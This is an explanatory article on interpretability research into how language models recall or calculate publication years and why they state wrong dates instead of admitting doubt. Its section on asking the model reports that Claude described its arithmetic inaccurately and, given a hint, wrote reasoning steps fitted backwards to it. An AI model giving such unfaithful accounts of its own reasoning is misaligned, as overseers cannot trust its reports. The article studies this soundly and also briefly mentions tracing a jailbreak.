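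Fixing the attention patterns makes the direct effect of one node of the graph on another a simple product:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the activation of the source feature, and w(s→t) is the combined weight of all direct paths from it to the target. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate output tokens, and the edges are these products. The edges into a node add up to its total input. In the illustration, the researcher subtracts each node's effect on "7" from its effect on "8":

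| Source | Activation | Weight towards "8" over "7" | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features for work described as recent | 4.0 | +0.35 | +1.4 |
| Features for Moreau and river forecasting | 5.0 | −0.30 | −1.5 |
| Features for research of the late 2010s | 2.0 | +0.25 | +0.5 |
| Error terms | – | – | +0.8 |
| Total | | | +1.2 |

In this graph, what the model has learned about the paper favours 2017, and the word "recent" nearly cancels that effect. But two thirds of the final gap comes from the error terms, which nobody can interpret. The features alone would still favour 2018, by 0.4.

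Real graphs are far larger and can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues prune them by calculating how much each node influences the output, directly and indirectly, and dropping the weakest. This typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces how much the graph explains by about a fifth. On one acronym-completion prompt, stricter pruning cut the graph from 236 nodes to 27. The share of the important nodes' inputs that came from features, rather than error terms or dropped nodes, fell from 0.87 to 0.58.

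The researchers then group similar features by hand, as with the three groups in the table above. Feature labels can be wrong even in simple cases. Working only from text examples, the team labeled one feature as representing any sum ending in 5, when it was for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9.

### Testing the claimed cause

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, researchers change the features' activations in the original model and see whether the output changes as predicted. In the illustration, setting the "recent" features to zero should remove 1.4 from the gap, leaving −0.2, so the model should print 2017. Reversing the sign of their activations, as Ameisen and colleagues usually do, should remove 2.8 and leave −1.6.

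Some of these tests are almost certain to succeed. If the graph has an edge from feature A to feature B, suppressing A will nearly always weaken B, because the experiment uses the same weights and fixed attention as the graph. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and say the real test is whether the effect continues through B to later features and the output. They also choose the range of layers in which an intervention has the largest effect, which biases the results towards agreement. For these reasons, the year the model prints is the most useful thing to check.

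The broader evidence for the graphs is moderately good. The team suppressed each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the graphs' predictions, finding a rank correlation of 0.72. When they disturbed the original and the corrected copy in the same way, the two responded similarly one layer later, but their responses differed more with each further layer. An explanation with one or two steps is therefore more trustworthy than one with six.

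Tracing a wrong year requires a random control, because a gap of 1.2 is small and many kinds of damage could close it, as Chen and colleagues' test with random neurons suggests. The researcher should suppress, say, a hundred random sets of active features, each with the same total activation as the "recent" group, and count how often the year changes to 2017. If a third of the sets do this, the effect is not specific to the "recent" features. The researcher should also record which year appears each time, since random damage might produce 2016 or 2019 as readily as 2017.

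Another control uses papers that the model correctly dates to 2018 when the prompt calls them recent. If suppressing the "recent" features changes those dates to 2017 as well, the intervention is overriding date information stored in the model, and its success with Moreau's paper is weak evidence that these features caused the wrong date.

Lindsey and colleagues compared interventions with one another. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged, which shows that the effect was specific. The comparison doesn't show how often suppressing an arbitrary set of features would have changed the answer. Ameisen and colleagues pushed their model in random directions, but to compare it with its copy, not to check a particular explanation.

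### Why asking the model doesn't work

The model's own explanation of why it wrote 2018 may be wrong, although asking for it would be much quicker than tracing the computation. The best-known evidence for this comes from arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 to get 95. Its graph had parallel paths. One estimated the sum as somewhere near 92, while another combined the final digits, 6 and 9, into a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, saying it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens.

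Ameisen and colleagues also computed the graph for the conversation in which Claude gave this explanation, and found the same features behind its answer of 95. Interventions supported the graph, though not perfectly. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which keeps the tens digit and ends in the last digit of 9 plus 9. Suppressing the features for 9 gave 91, where the same reasoning predicts 92.

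Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to learn to calculate without such a guide. The same reasoning applies to dates. People explain a publication year by saying that they looked it up or remember the conference, so a model asked why it gave 2018 is likely to answer in those terms. Because the question comes after the year, the model may also treat 2018 as settled and look for reasons to support it. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude a hint about a cosine it couldn't calculate, it similarly worked backwards from the hint and wrote intermediate steps to fit.

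Asking the model whether 2018 is correct has a different problem, because checking an answer can involve different parts of the network from producing it. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether 18 + 5 = 23. They found little sign that it calculated the sum first. Instead, certain attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, responded to whether 23 was consistent with 18 + 5.

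A model's reports about itself are sometimes right. According to a summary on RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated relay of Anthropic's interpretability posts, a July 2026 paper found that Claude has a small set of internal representations it can report on, and a much larger volume of automatic processing beneath them. The choice between two final digits may well be automatic, though nobody has tested this. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) applies circuit tracing to selected tokens of a model's written reasoning to detect where that reasoning departs from the internal computation.

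### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. Someone who traces a single wrong date will therefore probably learn little from the graph. The graphs fail for several reasons, most of which could apply to a citation.

The most serious limitation of attribution graphs is that they take attention patterns as given. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a multiple-choice question on the year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph showed that Claude answered B because of features on the letter B earlier in the prompt. It didn't show why the model had read from B and not from A or C, which was what needed explaining. If a model copied a wrong year from a neighbouring entry in a reference list, the graph would probably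 trace 2018 to an earlier "2018" without showing why the model had read from that entry.

The graphs also contain only active features, but some errors happen because a feature that should have been active was not. For example, the features that normally lead Claude to decline a question can be suppressed. If the model has a feature for Moreau's paper that would have supplied 2017, and the word "recent" kept it inactive, the graph would not contain it. The obvious remedy is to compare the graph with that of the matching prompt, where the feature should be active.

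Interventions often have to be much stronger than the graph implies. Setting a group of features to zero may do little, and researchers commonly have to push the features to a negative multiple of their normal value. To turn a request for an antonym into one for a synonym, Lindsey and colleagues inserted the synonym features at six times their natural strength. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism. In the illustration, suppose the model kept printing 2018 until the "recent" features reached minus three times their normal value. Based on the graph, zero should have been enough, so the graph must have left out other support for the wrong year.

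Long texts are also harder to trace. Anthropic says it takes a few hours of human effort to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words. A list of ten references runs to several hundred tokens, and the wrong year may be near the end.

### Improvements in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic made its method available to outsiders within two months. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a software library for open models and a website, run by Neuronpedia, where users can explore the graphs. The library, *circuit-tracer*, computes and displays the graph and lets the user set features to chosen values. It needs a transcoder already trained for the model being studied. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder takes about 210 hours on a high-end H100 chip for a model with 2 billion weights and about 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion.

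Kamath and colleagues addressed the attention problem in July 2025. An attention head gives each earlier position a score, and they showed how to split that score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the current position and one at the earlier one. In the question about World War II, the heads responded to features marking an option as the correct answer. When the researchers suppressed these features on 1945 and inserted them on another option, Claude's choice changed.

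They couldn't fully explain how the network had identified 1945 as correct, because error terms hid the inputs that came from the question. Identifying the correct date is the step that matters for a wrong publication year. The method also has a drawback, since it uses a different type of feature whose effects on one another through the neurons are no longer simple products. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) tries to simplify the model itself by training it further so that its attention uses fewer connections. Across ten graphs, a version of GPT-2 trained this way needed 3.4 times fewer attention heads than ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90% of the effects.

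Other researchers doubt that transcoders are necessary. Ameisen and colleagues found that their transcoder features gave better graphs than the model's own neurons. But Arora and colleagues traced circuits directly on neurons, and about 100 of them were enough to control a model's behaviour on a grammar task. They also recovered the steps from city to state to capital. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues in its subtitle that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". On 30 prompts, with the number of active units researchers usually use, one family of transcoders explained more of the computation than a thinned-out set of neurons did, but another family didn't. For tracing a wrong date, the choice between transcoders and neurons probably matters less than the error terms and the controls, but using neurons avoids having to train a transcoder.

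Researchers have also begun to automate the interpretation of attribution graphs. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups related features. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) also have a language model write and score a description of each group. They used it to find groups of features in Llama 3.1 8B responsible for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to give harmful advice. Learning whether wrong years share a cause requires tracing hundreds of them, and automation would make that practical.

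### No published trace of a wrong year

No published study appears to have traced a naturally occurring wrong year in a citation. In the closest case, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he didn't write. The trace shows why Claude answered at all when it didn't know. The researchers only suggest a plausible reason why it chose that paper, which is that Karpathy and the paper are both well known in deep learning. They also traced a publication year, 1995, in a reference to the journal *Polymer*, but that year was correct.

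None of the failures that Tan and colleagues studied involved citations, and their method worked least well on errors in calculation. The Moreau example therefore relies on methods that researchers have tested on capitals, sums and antonyms. The graph for a real wrong year might be much messier, with a dozen weak influences and a large error term.

Someone could try this on an open model, and it would be easy to list papers that the model misdates. OLMo would be an especially good choice because its training text is public, so the researcher could search it after the trace. A graph alone could show that the word "recent" produced 2018, but not what in the training data gave that word its influence.

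## How models recall a publication year and how they calculate one

Tracing can show which parts of a network make "2018" more likely than "2017", but interpreting the trace requires some idea of how models produce years. A model can recall a date, as it recalls the capital of a state, or calculate it from something else in the text, such as a journal's volume number. Most research on recall concerns people, places and companies. Only one published trace shows a model calculating a publication year, that of a 1995 paper in the journal *Polymer*.

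### The account from 2022 and 2023

Kevin Meng, Mor Geva, Neel Nanda and others developed the standard account of recall in 2022 and 2023. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) summarise it in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, with the example prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which a model should complete with "German".

On this account, attention in the early layers gathers information from the whole name at its last token. The feed-forward blocks in the next layers then add facts about Merkel to the residual stream at that position, a stage researchers call enrichment. Attention also carries the relation, here "mother tongue", to the end of the prompt, where attention uses it to pick the matching fact out of the enriched vector, and "German" gets the highest logit.

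Later experiments supported parts of this. For many relations, a simple linear formula could recover the answer from the vector at the name's last token. Before a model wrote anything, a classifier trained on such vectors could also estimate how much the model had stored about a subject.

If years work the same way, the vector at the end of a paper's title should already contain the paper's publication year. But a title may be fifteen tokens of ordinary words, so it identifies its subject less directly than a name does. The year also usually takes more than one token, so the model has to read it out in steps. When the relation comes after the subject, as in citation styles that put the year last, some of the enrichment can happen at later positions and in deeper layers.

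### Several routes to the same fact

Early descriptions of recall made it seem that a fact is stored in a particular layer. Hochman and colleagues tested this idea on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For each model, they used 2,000 prompts that it already answered correctly with a single token.

To find where enrichment was complete, they first copied the vectors for "Angela Merkel" at a given layer into all later layers and checked whether the model still answered "German". Then they tested which earlier layers were necessary. They fed the name directly into a higher layer and filled the skipped layers with values from the same prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the answer was still "German", the model could do without the skipped layers. They kept the longest jump that worked and searched again from there.

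For each fact, the researchers found a route, meaning a set of layers that was enough to produce the answer, but only if none were removed. They then continued the search past the point where enrichment had been complete, to see whether deeper layers could do the same job.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average layer where enrichment was complete, counting from 0 | 4.6 | 8.0 |
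| Average steps in the route, including the starting vector | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Routes that skipped at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different second route | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average layer where the second route ended | 13.9 | 18.1 |

For about a third of the prompts in each model, the researchers could also join the early layers of one route to the later layers of the other and still get the right answer.

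The evidence for the second routes is weaker. They appeared only when the researchers overwrote the model's values, and Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether a model uses them when it runs normally. The routes' position in the model also depended on the method. When the researchers filled the skipped layers with the last valid vector instead of values for Bill Gates, Llama's second routes ended at layer 17.7 on average, almost four layers deeper. But the researchers tried only some of the possible combinations, so there may be more routes than they found.

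This redundancy makes a single wrong date harder to explain. If a researcher switches off a feed-forward block and the model still prints 2018 for Moreau's paper, the block may have had nothing to do with the year, or another route may have taken over. If a change at layer 10 instead corrects the year, the computation probably passes through layer 10, but the faulty information could have come from any earlier layer. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the best place to edit a fact often differs from the place where tracing locates it. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit works by interrupting a necessary step, wherever the model stores the fact.

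Researchers can partly allow for this by switching off components in combination as well as one at a time. The study doesn't show what happens when recall goes wrong, because it included only correct answers. A wrong year might result when one route fails, or when two routes lead to different years, but nobody has tested either possibility.

### A direction for birth years

In research on recall, the closest case to a publication year is a person's birth year, which the model also has to produce as an answer. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, asked Llama 2 13B for the birth years of 1,000 well-known people. They recorded each answer and the residual stream, a vector of 5,120 numbers, at the last token of the name. They then used a form of regression to find the few directions in which the vectors varied most closely with the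 stated years.

Seven directions were enough to predict the stated years with an R² of 0.91, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. When the researchers shuffled the years among the people, they found no such directions.

To find out whether the model uses these directions, they changed the vectors and reran the model. Llama 2 correctly gives the philosopher Karl Popper's birth year as 1902. As they pushed his vector further along one direction, the answer changed to 1929, then 1957, 1964, 1968 and finally 2012. Pushing the other way gave 1882 and, at the greatest strengths, 1880.

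The direction evidently affects the answer, but the answer moved in large jumps. An R² of 0.91 still leaves a typical error of about 30% of the standard deviation of the years, which would be three years for a set of papers whose dates have a standard deviation of ten. Such a direction could help a model place a paper in the late 2010s, but it would hardly separate 2017 from 2018. The last digit probably depends on finer information that a handful of directions doesn't capture.

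*The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024) reports that three other models, with 7 or 8 billion weights, also use directions of this type when they compare two people's birth or death years.

Finding a direction that predicts a year is much easier than finding one that the model uses. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, demonstrated this on Llama 2 7B with 8,000 people born in the twentieth century. They trained probes to read the birth year from the vector at the end of the name in prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19". They tested a probe's direction by inserting one person's value along it into the run for another person and checking whether the predicted decade moved to match.

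An ordinary regression probe accounted for about 93% of the variation in birth years, but swapping values along its direction had no more effect than doing nothing. The reason lies in how regression assigns its weights. For each independent direction in the data, the weight is

w = cov / (var + λ/n)

where cov is the covariance between the value along that direction and the year, var is the variance of the value, n is the number of examples and λ is an optional penalty on large weights. Without a penalty, λ is zero, and a direction that barely varies can get a large weight from a tiny chance correlation. The variances and covariances below are invented, but n is 8,000 and λ is 10,000, as in the best penalised probe.

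| Direction | Variance | Covariance with the year | Weight without penalty | Weight with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used by the model | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| Almost constant | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1.0 | 0.00008 |

Without the penalty, the probe relies mostly on the direction that carries no real information. With it, that direction almost disappears.

The penalised probe read the birth years less well, accounting for about 75% of the variation, but swaps along its direction did change the output. The swaps cut the typical error in the predicted decade from 3.7 decades to 2.7. A direction that Emneby and colleagues trained specifically to change the output reduced it to 2.5. Even the best single direction controlled the decade only loosely, perhaps because the model also gets the year in other ways. Anyone who finds a "publication year" direction by regression should therefore test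 whether moving along it changes the printed year.

### Heads and features for time-specific facts

Many studies of years in language models put the year in the question. In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) used facts that change over time, such as who led South Korea in 2004 or which team a footballer played for in 1999. For each fact, they removed the network's connections one at a time, keeping those that mattered for the right answer. They then compared the remaining networks with the ones left for unchanging facts, such as the number of sides of a triangle.

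A few attention heads appeared in almost all the networks for time-specific facts and in none of the other networks. Park and colleagues, who call these temporal heads, switched them off and measured the effect on three types of question. The scores are average percentages before and after the heads were switched off.

| Model | Heads switched off | Time-specific facts | Unchanging facts | General questions |
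|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 29.7 → 25.6 | 61.8 → 61.7 | 55.4 → 54.9 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 1 | 22.4 → 19.8 | 62.7 → 62.6 | 49.7 → 49.5 |
| Phi-3 mini | 1 | 35.4 → 26.0 | 59.8 → 60.6 | 46.8 → 46.2 |

The effect is specific to time, which is impressive for one or two heads among about a thousand. But it is incomplete, since the models kept 73% to 88% of their scores on time-specific facts. Park and colleagues also found "backup" heads that took part in recalling some of these facts, which fits the redundancy described above.

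The heads also responded, though less strongly, when the prompt described the year as the one when Athens hosted the Summer Olympics. In another test, the researchers recorded a head's output on prompts the model answered correctly, then added that output while the model processed a prompt it had got wrong. This changed the answer from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev, the Russian president in 2009. When they repeated this with each head in Llama 2, one of the two temporal heads corrected the most answers.

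Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026), in *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, looked for the corresponding features in the feed-forward blocks, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. They found 31 features in layers 4 to 7 that were active for every year they tested, and about 40 for each individual year from 2020 to 2024. Some of these respond to events or topics of the period. One feature's description mentions the coronavirus pandemic. Another, in layer 14, supposedly detects stock-market terms but responds to people, places and events from particular years.

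When the researchers reversed the 31 general features, Gemma's score on questions about 2020 fell from 0.908 to 0.381. Reversing 31 random features lowered it to 0.736, so about a third of the drop may be damage that any such change would cause. Amplifying the features for a particular year worked poorly. On questions that didn't name a year, it raised the score for the 2020 answer from 0.071 to 0.177, while naming the year raised it to 0.351. Govindan and colleagues also applied Park and colleagues' method to Gemma. The method found temporal heads only in layers 0, 2 and 7, so it missed the features in layer 14.

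In all these experiments, the model was given a year and had to find the matching fact. When writing a citation, it usually has to find the year itself, so the studies don't show how a model chooses a publication year. They may explain what happens after it has written one. In Niimi's examples, GPT-4.1 wrote 2023 and then gave volume numbers that matched that year. Temporal heads could be one way a wrong year affects the fields after it, though nobody has tested this.

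### Neurons that respond to years

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, looked for neurons that respond to years in ten open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion weights. They gave each model every number from 1525 to 2524 twice, labelled once as a year and once as a plain number. A neuron counted as preferring years if its activation was higher for the year label on more than 95% of the numbers and the difference was large and statistically significant. Typically, between 0.67% and 1.71% of the neurons met these criteria, and most of them were in the middle and late layers.

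In the larger models, the 1,000 strongest such neurons were least active on average around a particular year, and more active for years further from it in either direction. Their average activation rose roughly with the logarithm of the distance from 2025. The best fit for past years, in layer 71 of Qwen2.5 72B, had an R² of 0.756.

On a logarithmic scale, neighbouring years become harder to tell apart the further back they are. The years 2017 and 2018 are eight and seven years before 2025, and the logarithms of those distances differ by 0.134. For 1967 and 1968 the difference is 0.017, almost eight times smaller. If models used this scale to choose a publication year, they should confuse neighbouring years more often for older papers. A large set of wrong dates would make this easy to check, provided the papers compared had similar numbers of citations.

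The evidence is only correlational, however. Li and colleagues read the neurons' activations but didn't change them, so the neurons may have no effect on the years the models write. The researchers also chose 2025 as the reference year. When they instead estimated it from the models' ratings of how similar two years are, the result ranged from 2010 for Llama 3.1 70B to 2024 for GPT-4o.

### What year the model takes it to be

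Which papers count as "recent" depends on the current year. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured the year a model treats as current. They did this indirectly by giving the model phrases such as "In 1960 there" and looking for the year at which the next word changed from the past tense to the present or future. They also asked the model directly what year it was, in ten different wordings.

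In 13 models without post-training, the change of tense came within 0.85 years of the end of the training data on average. Asking directly worked badly before post-training. OLMo 2 1B's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across wordings of the question. After the first stage of post-training, it gave 2023 every time.

The researchers then added a fixed number of years to every date in the post-training data and repeated this stage. In all eight versions they trained, the year the model stated moved by the same number, to within a year. The year implied by its verb tenses matched the new date in only one of the eight. Stating a different year in the prompt also changed the stated year more than the verb tenses. A version of OLMo 2 1B that they had trained with the year in its prompts stated the new year in 94.6% of 351 tests, but its verb tenses matched that year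 in only 1.7%. Verb tenses matched more often in some other models, but never in more than 53.3% of the tests.

The two notions of the present, one used to choose a tense and the other to answer the direct question, also differ inside the network. In OLMo 2 7B, van Adrichem and colleagues found a single direction, in layers 4 to 22 at the last token of the year, that controlled the tense. When they swapped its value between two prompts with different years, the tense usually changed to match. For the direct question, the layers and tokens that mattered varied with its wording.

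This may be relevant to papers that a model dates too late. If a user asks for recent work, the model may favour years close to what it treats as the present, and stating today's date in the prompt may shift one notion of the present without the other. Nobody knows which notion "recent" depends on. A researcher could test this by asking for recent papers in prompts that state different dates and comparing the years in the references.

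### Volume 36 of *Polymer*

The *Polymer* trace came out of research on arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They call it a lookup-table feature because it works like an entry in a memorised addition table. To see what else it did, they examined other texts in which it was active.

The feature was active on a table of astronomical observations, each lasting 38 or 39 minutes, where Claude had to predict the end of an observation that began at minute 6. The answer was minute 45. The feature was also active on citations. One passage about porous materials ended with a reference to K. Whang in *Polymer*, volume 36, page 837, and Claude completed it correctly with 1995.

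*Polymer* published its first volume in 1960 and at that time issued one a year, so the year of a volume was 1959 plus its number. For volume 36, that gives 1995. The researchers used the method of Ameisen and colleagues to draw an attribution graph for this token and found three groups of features.

| Features | Likely contribution |
|---|---|
| Journals founded around 1960 | The approximate starting year |
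| Journals founded in years ending in 0 | The last digit of the year before the first volume, 9 |
| Five features also found in ordinary sums, including the one for 6 + 9 | The addition itself, with a result ending in 5 |

The split is similar to the one in the addition 36 + 59, where one path estimated the size of the sum and another computed its last digit.

Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the feature for 6 + 9. This had a weak direct effect on the output, but its indirect effect, through the later features for the sum and the output, was strong enough to change the predicted year. When they replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, which gives a sum ending in 8, Claude wrote 1998.

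The author, journal, volume and page were already in the text, so only the year was wrong. Altering one step in an addition was enough to give a correct citation a plausible wrong date, three years off but in the right decade. The researchers introduced the fault themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that real wrong dates arise this way.

The passage also contained two earlier references, dated 1995 and 1996, so Claude might have copied the year. The experiment makes it unlikely that copying is the whole explanation, because replacing an addition feature should have little effect on a copied number. The experiment does not show how the model recognised that it should add, or how it selected the founding date and the volume as the numbers to add. The researchers describe this as a challenge for future work.

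In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Subhash proposes a different account of addition, in which models represent numbers on a helix and add them much as one adds angles on a clock face. The helix combines a straight line for size with circles for repeating patterns. On a clock with ten hours, nine hours after 6 is 5, the last digit of 36 + 1959. The line and the circles would correspond roughly to the two paths in Claude's sums, but nobody has tested the helix account on citations.

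### What errors of calculation would look like

If a model calculates a year from a volume number, its mistakes should follow a pattern. If it has the journal's founding date wrong by one year, its dates for every volume would be off by one year in the same direction. An error in the last digit would usually leave the decade right, as in the experiment with 1998. Misprints in the training data wouldn't normally shift all of a journal's dates by the same amount.

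Some journals also don't follow the rule of one volume a year. *Polymer* itself began issuing many volumes a year in 2015. Volume 58 appeared that February, but counting one volume a year from 1960 would date it to 2017. A model that relied on the old rule would give the wrong year even if it had the correct volume number.

Whether a model can calculate the year also depends on the order of the fields. In the *Polymer* reference, the volume came before the year. In APA style, the year comes first, so the model can't calculate it from a volume it hasn't written yet, unless the user supplied one. The model can then calculate a wrong volume from a wrong year, which may be how GPT-4.1 arrived at the volume numbers that matched 2023.

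When a model writes a whole reference itself, it probably calculates few of its correct years from the volume. Chen and colleagues found that error rates hardly differed among eight citation styles. If writing the volume first helped much, models should have dated papers noticeably better in the styles that put the year last.

### Other clues to a year

A model could work out a date from several clues, including the volume number, but there is much less evidence for the others.

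| Clue | How it suggests a year | How it can mislead | Evidence that models use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume number | One volume a year from a known start | Some journals issue several a year | One traced citation, confirmed by intervention |
| arXiv number | It begins with the year and month, so 1512 means December 2015 | The published version may be from a later year | None |
| DOI | Some publishers include a year | The printed issue may come out a year later | The footnote in the Concord case fits, but has other explanations |
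| Neighbouring references | Papers cited together are often close in date, and some lists are in date order | A list can mix old and new work | None for citations |
| Subject matter | A paper on the coronavirus pandemic is unlikely to predate 2020 | Topics last for years | Features respond to events of a period, but nobody has tested them on papers |
| The user's wording | "Recent" or a year in a template suggests a late date | The paper may be older | GPT-4.1's references dated 2023, without a trace |

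Researchers could test most of these clues without access to a model's internal values, by changing only one clue in a real reference that ends with the year. For example, they could change the volume in the *Polymer* reference from 36 to 39. A model that calculates the year should change its answer from 1995 to 1998, while one that has memorised the paper's date should still answer 1995. For an arXiv paper, they could change the first two digits of the arXiv number.

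The test would be most informative on papers that the model dates wrongly. If the wrong year changes with the volume number, the model was probably calculating, and the error may come from a wrong assumption about the journal's founding date or publication schedule. If the year stays the same no matter which clue the researchers change, it more likely came from memory.

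## Why the model states a date instead of saying it is unsure

A model that dates Moreau's paper on river levels to 2018 could instead have left the year out or told the user to check it. Chat models do decline some questions, and researchers have traced part of how Claude 3.5 Haiku does so. The mechanism they found responds mainly to names and takes effect at the start of a reply, whereas a year usually comes in the middle of a reference. Two other obstacles to expressing doubt are that most tests reward a guess over an admission of uncertainty, and that a model seems to assess its own answer only after writing it.

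### Declining as the default

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model had no information about that name. When they gave it the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without chat formatting, it wrote "Pickleball". In a chat, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

They then computed the attribution graph for the first token of the apology. Features related to sports pushed towards naming a sport, but a group they call "can't answer" features pushed more strongly towards apologising. These features are active in text where an assistant lacks information or questions the premise of a request. Features that respond to almost any chat prompt activate this group directly, so Claude seems to lean towards declining at the start of every chat. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen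 this tendency, and they too appear to be active for any name unless something suppresses them.

When Claude is asked about Michael Jordan, the basketball player, features specific to Jordan activate others that the researchers label "known entity" and "known answer". These suppress the "can't answer" group, and Claude replies "Basketball".

Four months earlier, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had found the main parts of this account in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the residual stream as a small number of active features, and asked the models about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and excluded the rest. At the last token of the name, some features were active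 almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones. The film *12 Angry Men* activated a "known" feature, while the invented *20 Angry Men* and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated an "unknown" one.

These features affect whether a model declines to answer. In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Removing that feature's direction from the weights made refusals much rarer, while strengthening the "known" feature reduced them only slightly. All the effects were weaker in the larger models. The autoencoders came from models without chat training, so Ferrando and colleagues think that chat training taught the models to refuse based on a distinction they had already learned in pretraining.

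### Josh Batson and Andrej Karpathy

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude to name one paper by Josh Batson, a co-author of their study. Claude apologised and said it couldn't confidently name one. The graph for this response resembled the one for Batkin, with the "can't answer" features active and the "known answer" features inactive.

When the researchers asked the same question about Andrej Karpathy, who is far better known, Claude gave the wrong answer mentioned earlier, a famous ImageNet paper by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. Several of the "known" features from the Jordan prompt were active, though more weakly, and they suppressed the features that would have led Claude to decline to answer. The researchers think Claude recognised Karpathy's name and so behaved as if it also knew one of his papers.

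They tested the account by changing the features in each prompt:

| Prompt | Change to the features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Activate "known answer" | Claude named a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | Suppress "known answer" | It sometimes gave words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Jordan's sport | Activate "unknown name" | It did not decline |
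| Batson's paper | Activate "known answer" | It made up an answer |
| Karpathy's paper | Suppress the "known" features | It declined, once the suppression was strong enough |

The third result doesn't fit, because if features for unfamiliar names promote refusals, activating them should have made Claude less willing to answer about Jordan. Most interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity, a common problem with attribution graphs.

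The Karpathy test also lacks a control. Suppressing the same features might make Claude decline even when it would otherwise name a real paper, since suppressing them in the Jordan prompt produced signs of doubt about a correct answer. The test shows that these features help Claude answer, but to show that they caused the error, the researchers would need to find that the features were more active than they should have been, given how little Claude could recall of Karpathy's papers.

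### When the subject is familiar and the fact is wrong

The Karpathy error came from a familiar name, and a larger study suggests that errors of this type are hard to detect from a model's internal states. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model 12,293 factual prompts. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as "associated", meaning that it relied on what the model had learned about the subject. One example is the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city that appears with his name in many texts. In "unassociated" errors, the name had less influence on the answer.

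| | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Number in Llama 3 8B | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| AUC of methods for detecting them in Llama | 0.48 to 0.69 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Share declined after training to refuse them | 33% | 82% |

An AUC of 0.5 is chance, so some methods did no better than chance at separating associated errors from correct answers. Part of the similarity follows from the definition of associated errors, which selects errors that depend on the name as much as correct answers do. But changes to the internal vectors at the name and at the last token also affected associated errors and correct answers in similar ways, and the definition didn't use those changes.

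For the most-read group of Wikipedia subjects, 14% of all answers were associated errors and 34% were other errors. For the least-read group, 1% were associated errors and 94% were other errors. Associated errors therefore made up about three in ten wrong answers about the popular subjects and about one in a hundred about the obscure ones.

Wrong dates may divide in the same way. A famous paper's title appears near many different years in training text, and when a model gives the wrong one, its internal state may be nearly the same as when it recalls the right one. For an obscure paper, the state should look different, which gives the model more basis for declining to give a date.

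### Whether the circuit can act on a year

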